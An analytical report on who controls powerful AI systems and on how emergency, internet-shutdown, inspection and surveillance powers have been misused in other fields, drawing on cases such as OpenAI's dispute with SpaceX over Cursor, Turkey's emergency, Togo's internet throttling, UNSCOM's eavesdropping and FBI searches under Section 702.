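OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI wrote that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI also made a shorter argument about safety, writing that it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to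 provide for "safety at scale" and that it felt a new level of responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its next and more capable model.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. SpaceX sells competing AI products, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) judged that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. According to IDC, developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the cutoff would have done little to keep those models from a dangerous individual. It makes more sense if OpenAI distrusted SpaceX itself, for instance over what the company might do with the models' outputs.

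OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI.

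If the new protections address the original concern, OpenAI used the threat of exclusion to obtain safer terms, and the public may have gained. If OpenAI mainly obtained money or computing power, it gave up a stated safety concern for something unrelated, as critics say the government did with chip exports. The full contract might show which of these happened. The public facts make a weak case for capture, because users kept their access and nobody has identified a loss to the people OpenAI's terms protect.

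### Who gets the strongest tools first?

From the start, Anthropic defended its decision to give Claude Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations as a safety measure.

The first argument for such tiered access is that if defenders get a model that finds software flaws before attackers do, they can repair many of those flaws before anyone exploits them. Outsiders also benefit when the chosen organisations maintain widely used software. If the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update gets the repair. A developer can also watch a few dozen partners much more closely than millions of users, and can remove one without switching the model off for the rest. Without tiers, the developer would have to release the model to everyone, including attackers, or to nobody, and withholding it would leave the flaws for the next capable model to find.

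Outsiders benefit much less when they run software that nobody else uses. A regional hospital with its own booking system gains nothing when a bank repairs its software, and the hospital is less likely than the bank to know anyone at an AI company. The AI company, a private firm, then decides which of them to defend, and the hospital may have no way to appeal. The firm can profit from that decision, because its partners have a reason to stay on good terms with it and perhaps to buy its other products. A security company that it leaves out has to compete against rivals with a better tool.

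An outsider could detect favouritism by comparing the organisations that a developer accepted with those it turned away, and checking whether they ran equally important systems. This requires published criteria and a record of refusals. An attacker could use very detailed criteria to write a false application, so a developer might publish only the categories it admits, such as water companies or hospitals, and show individual refusals to an outside reviewer. The review would delay some defenders' access to the model.

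The problem remains even if a government makes the decision. When US officials eased their suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026, federal agencies were among the first organisations they allowed to use it again. Those agencies have systems to defend, but the government was in effect deciding on its own access.

### Checking one fact instead of reading everything

A monitor cannot misuse extra information that it never receives. Ansari describes a simple proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that needs no new hardware. Cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If a provider passed on only the warnings, a regulator would learn that a company had used, say, half of the threshold, but would not see its daily records. The provider would still see those records because it needs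 them for billing.

Hiding information from the provider takes special hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to prove which model produced an answer without exposing the parties' confidential inputs to each other. In outline, it works like this:

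1. The sealed environment computes a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model.
2. It takes fingerprints of the inputs and the output as well.
3. It signs the results with a secret key, and adds a fresh random number to prevent reuse.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.

To save work, the environment can sign a whole batch at once. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains, which it signs. Confirming that one entry belongs to a batch of N takes only about log₂ N other fingerprints, or 10 for a batch of 1,024. Random data mixed into each entry prevents anyone from working out what the other entries contain. A regulator could use such a report to confirm that a company was running the version of a model that had passed its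 tests, without reading any conversations.

Parts of this are already commercial. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a sealed virtual machine and publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anthropic has published a technical approach that adds privacy guarantees for prompts and outputs.

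Training is harder to check, because the important claims cover months of work on thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the supervising processors in the FlexHEG design issue receipts for their chips' work, then combine them into one broader statement, for example that a company's training stayed below an agreed limit. This protects privacy only if the machines can combine the receipts automatically. Otherwise, a human inspector has to see the detailed receipts. The proposal suggests letting the inspector read them in a controlled room, under the company's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember, though an expert can remember a rival's most valuable design choice.

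These methods require trusting whoever makes the sealed hardware. Mathematical proofs of a calculation could reduce that reliance, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing proof systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Their method needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. It assumes that models that behave differently tend to leave different traces in their internal calculations, so it gives statistical assurance rather than the near-certainty of a full proof.

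Narrow checks also miss anything they weren't designed to detect. A report that an approved model was running doesn't show whether a user asked it to help with an attack. A developer could run a classifier inside the sealed environment and release only its warnings, but whoever chose the classifier could set it to look for political criticism instead of dangerous requests. Publishing the classifier's fingerprint would let others detect a later change, but it wouldn't show whether the original classifier was a bad choice.

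After an attack, investigators may need the logs that these methods conceal. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists tracing incidents among the main reasons to keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that storing the data needed for later checks would cost little, but that storing users' data raises confidentiality concerns. Encryption would reduce the risk of leaks, but whoever held the decryption key could still read everything.

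## How often have emergency and shutdown powers been misused in other fields?

Powers to stop AI systems are too new to show how often governments misuse them, but governments have been declaring emergencies for much longer and cutting off the internet for at least a decade. The more useful studies of these older powers count all the uses they can find, or compare countries that used a power with countries that did not. A list of notorious abuses can't show how often a power is misused, because it leaves out the proper uses.

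### Democracies under a state of emergency

A state of emergency lets a government act immediately by postponing or suspending some of the usual legal checks. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

The pair had described their method a year earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democratic decline with data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The data showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown over about 40 years. They matched these cases to records of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

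The 75 per cent is a relative increase. If, for illustration, 2 in 100 democracies started to decline in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so under a state of emergency, which leaves 96 or 97 that would not. The estimate also depends on modelling choices. The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent.

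Neither figure shows that emergencies cause decline. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism can damage a democracy by itself and also prompt an emergency declaration, and a leader who already means to dismantle the courts may declare an emergency while doing so. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, since they may be a symptom of democratic decline and may also speed it up.

Turkey shows how hard it can be to separate justified use of emergency powers from misuse. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. By early 2019 his government had jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The coup attempt justified some response, but the government dismissed far more people than could plausibly have plotted it, and the emergency made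 those dismissals much easier to carry out.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers. If so, a government that wants to silence its critics can do so largely with ordinary police and laws.

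### What governments do with the extra powers

Democratic decline is an indirect measure of misuse, since a government can abuse emergency powers without overturning the constitution. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have spent years on the more direct question of how governments behave once they have these powers.

One measure of misuse is how often governments break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, or about 13 per cent. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. This is one of the few figures in the field that gives misuse as a share of all cases, but it measures illegality rather than capture, since a government can break a procedural rule while rescuing people from a flood or arrest journalists while following every rule.

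The same study found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because each extra requirement is another rule that a hurried government can break, and a government that expects a refusal may skip the vote. The finding does not necessarily mean that requiring approval encourages abuse.

The design of the rules also affects how often governments use emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared them significantly more often. Where such provisions exist, governments use them more when declaring an emergency is easy, but *State of Emergency* (2024) finds this effect of ease only for natural disasters,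 not for political turmoil. Procedural hurdles apparently deter governments less when they feel threatened by their opponents, which is also when they have most to gain from misuse.

Declaring an emergency has also become easier. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the share of countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions rose from about 70 per cent at the end of the Second World War to about 90 per cent by 2000, and the provisions list more and more grounds for using them.

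### Do stronger powers save lives?

Natural disasters are a good test of whether governments use emergency powers honestly, because governments can't stage them. If the powers work as intended, countries that grant more of them should have fewer disaster deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this in *Emergencies*, using data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011.

They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers that a government gains in an emergency: whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the media. They then related the score to the number of deaths, allowing for how many people the disaster affected, the size of the population, income, the form of government and other factors. In their main result,

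deaths with powers ÷ deaths without = e^(0.807 × difference in score)

About 2.2 times as many people died under constitutions that grant all of these powers as under constitutions that grant none. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 4 times. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect.

Bjørnskov and Voigt take this as a sign that governments misuse the powers, but one of their own checks makes that harder to accept. If misuse caused the deaths, the gap in deaths between countries whose constitutions grant broad emergency powers and those whose constitutions grant weaker ones should widen in years when the government declared an emergency. They found no significant widening, and no significant effect of declaring an emergency, though they could not estimate either very precisely. Perhaps countries that write broad powers into their constitutions also tend to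 have poor building standards or weak rescue services. The safer conclusion is that broad powers brought no visible benefit, which still matters for the argument that they are needed to save lives.

*This time is different?* (2021) summarises Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on terrorism, which is open to a similar doubt. Countries that declared an emergency after an attack became more repressive and then suffered more attacks. But governments are more likely to declare emergencies when they expect more violence, so the emergencies may not have caused the later attacks.

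### The pandemic as a common test

Nearly every government faced COVID-19 at about the same time in early 2020, which made their choices unusually easy to compare. By 10 May, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* puts the total for the whole pandemic at 125 or more.

Bjørnskov and Voigt compared two explanations for the emergency declarations in the first wave. If governments were simply trying to save lives, public health conditions should predict which ones declared an emergency. If they were also pursuing power, how easily they could declare one and what powers they would gain should predict it. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that political incentives largely explained the declarations, as in earlier emergencies.

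They also counted actions against journalists, including arrests, bans on reporting and new laws restricting the press, and concluded that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to curb the media. Such actions are a sensible place to look for misuse, because arresting a reporter does little to stop a disease from spreading. A government could argue that false rumours about a disease can kill people, and several countries made it a crime to spread "fake news" for this reason. But they didn't define "fake", which left officials to decide what counted.

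Some measures protected public health but were also used to avoid oversight. Serbia banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban prevented its parliament from meeting. As a result, parliament did not hold the vote that the constitution required to confirm the state of emergency. The limit on gatherings was reasonable during an epidemic, but using it to avoid a vote was unreasonable because a parliament can meet in a larger hall or by video.

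Counts of declared emergencies also leave out governments that used similar powers without a declaration. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that many governments used decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. Officials could get around a strict law on AI shutdowns in a similar way if a looser law let them achieve the same result, as they did when they used export rules to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

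### Switching off the internet

An internet shutdown is the closest parallel to a national off switch for AI. One authority gives an order, a few companies carry it out, and people who have done nothing wrong lose a service they rely on. The digital-rights organisation Access Now counts these shutdowns with a coalition of more than 366 groups. It includes any deliberate disruption that makes electronic communications unusable for a certain population or place, such as slowing a network or blocking a messaging app.

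Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, report at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the most since counting began in 2016. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for about half of the total.

| Context in 2025 | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
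| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School and university exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns, so protests and elections together account for 70 cases, or 22 per cent of the total. The rest had other triggers, such as communal violence and religious holidays.

Outside India, where the law requires governments to publish shutdown orders, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety. That can be plausible, as in Russia, where officials blamed many shutdowns on drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. Togo's restrictions are harder to defend. After protests against a new constitution in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and other services, and from 1 July to 5 September they slowed the internet every day from 9 a.m. to midnight.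 A real danger would be unlikely to stop at midnight every night for more than two months, but the hours fit well with a wish to keep people from organising.

Not all 313 shutdowns involved the capture of a safety control. The conflict figure includes air strikes on power and telecommunications equipment, which do not misuse a power meant to protect the people who use that equipment. Foreign forces or governments also imposed 18 of the year's shutdowns from outside the affected territory.

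Exam shutdowns fail the tests for a different reason. Iraq, Syria and other countries cut internet access to prevent cheating, and the government gains little except a more credible exam. The shutdowns do a lot of harm to everyone else, and their benefit is doubtful because students can still cheat with an ordinary phone call and a hidden earpiece. These shutdowns look like bad policy pursued in good faith. The protest and election shutdowns come closest to capture, because a government under challenge gains directly when its opponents can't communicate, though even then some officials may have been trying to stop a riot.

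### Eleven exam shutdowns or fifty-nine?

Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) counts 59 exam-related internet shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now counts 11. The difference is largely in what each counts as a single shutdown. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* treats a series of disruptions as one case if they follow from one decision. Access Now therefore counts Iraq's exam season as 6 cases, although it involved 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region.

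Counting decisions makes more sense than counting outages when studying misuse, since an official who orders 20 outages in one document has misused the power once. The number and length of the outages matter more to the people cut off. Access Now also counts a long-running block once for each year it lasts, so its yearly totals include blocks ordered in earlier years.

Labelling a case also requires judgment. Access Now records the government's stated justification and what it considers the actual cause in separate columns. This is useful because differences between the two are the closest thing in the data to evidence of a pretext. But Access Now campaigns against every shutdown, and its researchers decide what the actual cause was.

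In the Internet Society's data, 70.8 per cent of the shutdowns recorded from 2019 to 2025 lasted a day or less, and 95.4 per cent ended within 30 days. Most were therefore over before a court could have heard a challenge. But the blocks on particular services that were still active had a median age of more than 900 days, so a measure that starts in a crisis can easily become permanent.

Shutdowns may also spread from one government to another. Among countries with no previous recorded shutdown, 9.5 per cent of those bordering a country with an active shutdown imposed one the following year, compared with about 1 per cent of those without such a neighbour. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so imitation is only one possible explanation.

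### A court that ruled after five months

In August 2019 the Indian government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off the region's phones and internet. The government argued that militants would otherwise use the networks to organise violence, a serious concern in a region with a long insurgency. The shutdown also made it harder for millions of people to object to losing their autonomy.

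Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor in Kashmir, challenged the shutdown because her staff could not work. On 10 January 2020, India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that a suspension must be proportionate and cannot be indefinite, and that the government must publish its orders so that people can contest them. The court did not restore the service, but it told the authorities to review their own orders. Later that month, they brought back slow mobile internet for a limited list of websites.

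Full-speed mobile service returned only in February 2021. The Internet Society report puts the shutdown at more than 550 days, the longest in any democracy. The court took about 158 days to rule, and the restrictions lasted more than twice that long after the ruling. A government that wanted to prevent protest during the change of status would have achieved that aim well before the first hearing ended.

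The ruling improved transparency more than it helped the people who brought the case. Access Now says that its Indian figures are so complete partly because courts have required the authorities to publish their orders. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS went further in 2025 and declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful. Campaigners in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns before the High Court there. Such rulings can raise the expected penalty for future shutdowns, but they come too late to help anyone during the shutdown being challenged.

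### Trains that would not start

Private companies can also hold an off switch that their customers may not know about. In 2022 a Polish repair workshop, SPS, serviced several Impuls trains for a regional railway. It had won the work over Newag, the trains' manufacturer. After the servicing, the trains would not start, although their diagnostics showed no fault.

SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted and analyzed the software from the trains' computers. They reported in December 2023 that it contained hidden locks. One version disabled a train that had stood for ten days at coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. The software could also lock a train when a component was replaced or a set date arrived. The researchers found a sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock. They also examined trains from other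 railways and found locks in many of them.

Newag denied putting such code in its trains. It called the claims slander by competitors, suggested that somebody else had tampered with the software, and sued SPS and the researchers. The cases were still undecided at the end of 2024. SPS had an interest in blaming Newag, but tampering is an unconvincing explanation for locks in trains belonging to several railways, particularly locks that penalised Newag's competitors.

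If the researchers are right, this was sabotage of a customer's property for commercial gain, not the capture of a safety control, because nobody claimed that the locks protected anyone. The case matters more because it suggests that such sabotage is hard to detect. The railway saw only trains that had broken down after a repair, so it was natural to suspect the repairer. The cause was found because a workshop in danger of losing its business paid specialists to read machine code. An AI company whose chips ran slowly because of hidden firmware would have the same difficulty finding the cause, with far more complicated hardware.

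### Starlink and one person's discretion

Ukraine's army came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, could therefore influence where Ukrainian forces could operate.

In the best-known case, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. According to Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, the Ukrainians had believed that coverage there was already on, but it never had been. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson was correcting his earlier account, published in extracts from the biography in September 2023, which said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage as the drones approached the fleet.

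In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Soldiers lost contact and drones stopped working, according to the report. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

The difference between the two episodes matters because withdrawing a service from soldiers who are already relying on it in battle is much more serious than declining to extend it to a new area. Any supplier may decline to extend a service, and a company has good reason to hesitate before it helps with an attack on a nuclear power's fleet.

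Neither episode meets the second test for capture, because nobody has shown that Musk or SpaceX gained anything. The reported motive in both was fear of nuclear escalation, which is a concern for other people's safety. But in both, one person could make a decision with military consequences for a country at war. There was no published standard for the decision, and Ukraine had no one to appeal to and no way to know whether his judgment was good.

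### What the counts miss

Abuses attract more attention than proper uses, so collections of known cases exaggerate how common misuse is. Suppose officials use a power 1,000 times and abuse it 50 times, a rate of 5 per cent. If observers record 80 per cent of the abuses and only 10 per cent of the proper uses, they will have 40 abuses and 95 proper uses on record. The apparent rate of abuse is about 30 per cent, roughly six times the true rate.

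Some research deliberately selects cases that ended badly. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, compared five democracies that declined, including India and Hungary. The comparison can show how leaders in such countries use emergency measures, but it can't be used to estimate how often emergencies end badly, because it leaves out the countries where they ended well.

Other gaps in the data make the counts too low. Access Now believes that Myanmar's army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody has been able to document. China appears only twice in the 2025 count, because its government has little need for sudden shutdowns when censorship is permanent, and because reporting one is very dangerous for activists there. A country's total therefore partly reflects how freely people can collect evidence. Governments can also disguise a shutdown as an accident. During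 protests in Kenya in 2024, the government denied planning any restrictions, and internet providers blamed undersea cables for what was probably a deliberate disruption. Evidence also disappears over time, and one of the main public sources of measurements no longer offers its data from before 2022.

Nobody keeps a comparable count of failures to act. The 853 declarations in the study of unlawful emergencies leave out the floods and epidemics in which a government should have declared an emergency but did not, perhaps because it feared a court challenge or could not get the votes. Without that count, we cannot tell whether stricter rules would prevent more harm than they cause.

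Threats are the hardest misuse to count. If a telephone company gives in to a minister's hint about its licence, the network stays on and there is no outage to measure. A holder whose threats always worked would appear in these data never to have misused the power.

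## How often have inspection, surveillance and licensing powers been misused in other fields?

Counts of misuse are rarer for inspection, surveillance and licensing powers than for internet shutdowns, which everyone affected notices. An inspector can copy a document for his own government, or an analyst can run an improper search, without the people affected noticing. The best evidence on weapons inspection is a single episode in Iraq. For surveillance, there are audits of individual searches, and for licensing there are court records and economists' estimates of the effects on wages and quality.

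### Eavesdroppers among the weapons inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check compliance and gave it the right to go anywhere at any time. UNSCOM had no formal budget. Governments lent and paid almost all its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that later replaced it. Governments also supplied much of UNSCOM's equipment, and the United States used this dependence to eavesdrop on Iraq in two ways.

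UNSCOM knew about one of the operations. The Iraqi units that hid evidence of the country's weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to record those units' coded messages, which Britain, Israel and the United States then decoded. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages to its National Security Agency (NSA).

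In a January 1999 *Washington Post* article, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, US officials admitted that Washington kept some material from UNSCOM, including some that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. They said that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work and that the destabilising material had proved of little value. UNSCOM could not check what Washington was keeping. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to the NSA's headquarters to look at the raw material.

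The other operation was more serious. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the US technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary military messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps' troop rotation policy. According to Gellman's sources, the US government told neither Ekeus nor his successor, Richard Butler, about the interception, though the CIA told their American deputy.

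The US government never confirmed the hidden antennas. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Ekeus did not believe the story at first because, he said, Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. A senior US official had said in January that the United States put no agents on UN teams, but by March spokesmen for four parts of the government declined to repeat any categorical denial.

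Other allegations are supported by less evidence. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarises press reports, based on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, that information gained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. In 2002 Ekeus himself accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections and of sometimes creating crises that could serve as grounds for military action. But The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* noted that he was unclear about which incidents had happened while he was in charge.

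If Gellman's sources were right, the antennas come close to meeting all three tests for capture. The inspections were meant to protect Iraq's neighbours and others from its weapons, the United States gained military intelligence, and the inspections became less credible without getting better at finding weapons. However, Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, so watching its army arguably protected its neighbours too. The scanners are a less clear case of capture because they taught UNSCOM how Iraq concealed its weapons.

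The officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms control. They told Gellman that the stakes were so high, and discovery so unlikely, that the risk was worth taking. But much of the harm from discovery would fall on UNSCOM and the people it protected, so the officials had an incentive to give that harm too little weight.

### What it cost the inspections

Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and all monitoring on 31 October, months before the newspapers reported any spying, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile governments, and it was at least partly right. But it had also hidden weapons programmes, so it had reason to want the inspectors out whether or not they were spying.

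The disclosures made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility, and Russia called for it to be abolished. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, but inspectors did not get back into Iraq until late 2002. UNMOVIC's review finds that Iraq resumed banned missile work while they were away. No one can say how much of that absence was due to the spying, because Iraq also demanded an end to economic sanctions, and the United States and Britain had just bombed it.

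A UN panel proposed remedies in March 1999. It wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It also wanted dealings with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Agencies could give the inspectors information but get none back.

UNMOVIC hired its own staff and bought most of its own equipment, which made it more independent than its predecessor, UNSCOM. But the staff UNSCOM borrowed from governments cost it nothing, many governments lent their best experts in the early years, and its first team was in Iraq within two months of the commission's creation. UNMOVIC found that few people had mass-produced chemical or biological weapons, and that they came from very few countries. An international AI inspectorate would probably face a similar shortage,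 since most people who have trained a frontier model work for a small number of companies.

### The nuclear agency and its accusers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already had rules of this kind. Its Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions or disclose confidential information. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its inspection agreements, requires the agency to protect industrial secrets and not to pass what it learns to other states, with limited exceptions, such as reports that its governing board needs.

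International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors have narrower access than UNSCOM's did. They work within an agreement the country has signed, and the country can reject individual inspectors, though the agency's board can take up repeated refusals. The power to reject inspectors gives a government some protection against spies, but also lets it keep out skilled inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

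Iran has repeatedly accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of helping its enemies. In March 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had revealed confidential details about the location of nuclear materials and facilities. The day before, Grossi had said that a new enrichment facility at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not yet visited it (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*). In September, after the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the agency an accomplice in preparing a war (ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026)). In November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said that Grossi was passing information to the enemy (Prensa Latina's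 *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)).

The press accounts of Eslami's accusation cite no document or intercepted message to support it. Iran also has an interest in discrediting the agency, which cannot account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Still, Iran's suspicion is understandable, because Grossi reports to a board that includes the United States, which has bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An inspector can follow every confidentiality rule and still produce a report that helps someone choose targets. Iran has restricted inspections since the attacks, so the rest of the world now knows less about the uranium.

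### Searching the messages of Americans

Surveillance agencies usually keep records of their searches, which makes it possible to estimate a rate of misuse. The best figures come from surveillance under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government collect the electronic messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target and required US companies to help. Messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners were collected too.

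FBI staff can search part of this material for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The rules require that a search be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruling, written in April 2022 and published in May 2023, reported more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules.

The figure counts improper searches, not people, and one employee could run thousands at once. The yearly total of FBI searches for information about Americans had been far higher, although *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) presents the figure as the total for a single year. The government counted about 3 million searches in the year to November 2021. About 1.9 million of them came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI was looking for possible victims.

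In one of the improper searches, an analyst who suspected foreign influence looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the names or other identifiers had enough of a foreign connection to justify a search. Staff also looked up 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd. A later ruling described an October 2022 search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a local police chief.

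Most of these searches were probably not examples of capture. The FBI blamed its staff's misunderstanding of the rules, and nobody has shown that the analyst who searched for the donors was working for a rival candidate. Staff who follow a weak lead because searching is easy gain little personally. The search for the judge is more worrying because he had complained about an official, though not about the FBI. A government that wanted to investigate its critics could have run the same searches, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

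The FBI changed its procedures from mid-2021. Until then, its search system had included Section 702 material by default, and staff now had to choose it. Large batches of searches needed a lawyer's approval, and the most sensitive ones needed approval from senior officials. In an internal audit published in 2023, the share of searches that met the standard rose from 82 to 96 per cent. The number of searches also fell steeply:

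| Year to November | FBI searches for information about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | about 119,000 |
| 2023 | about 57,000 |
| 2024 | about 5,500 |

Some of the lost searches were useful, such as those that could have warned people about hackers, but the totals do not show how many. The count may also be incomplete. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in 2026 that more than 99 per cent of searches followed the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's article, says that an undisclosed court ruling faulted the government for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. If so, the auditors never saw those searches, and the 99 per cent figure does not cover them. Macon reports that the ruling dates from 17 March 2026 and was still secret in November, two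 months after the legal deadline for declassifying it.

Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), but collection under it continues because the surveillance court approves it a year at a time and the current orders run until March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House passed a bill in April that would renew the law until 2029, with a monthly review of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The Senate refused in June to take it up.

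By late November, supporters of renewal wanted to attach it to a larger bill before the new Congress met in January. They feared that a Democratic majority would require warrants, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection. That figure measures how useful the collection is, but it provides little information about searches for Americans, which are all that a warrant rule would restrict.

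### The wiretaps in Athens

An outsider took over a wiretapping system in Greece in 2004–05. *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case.

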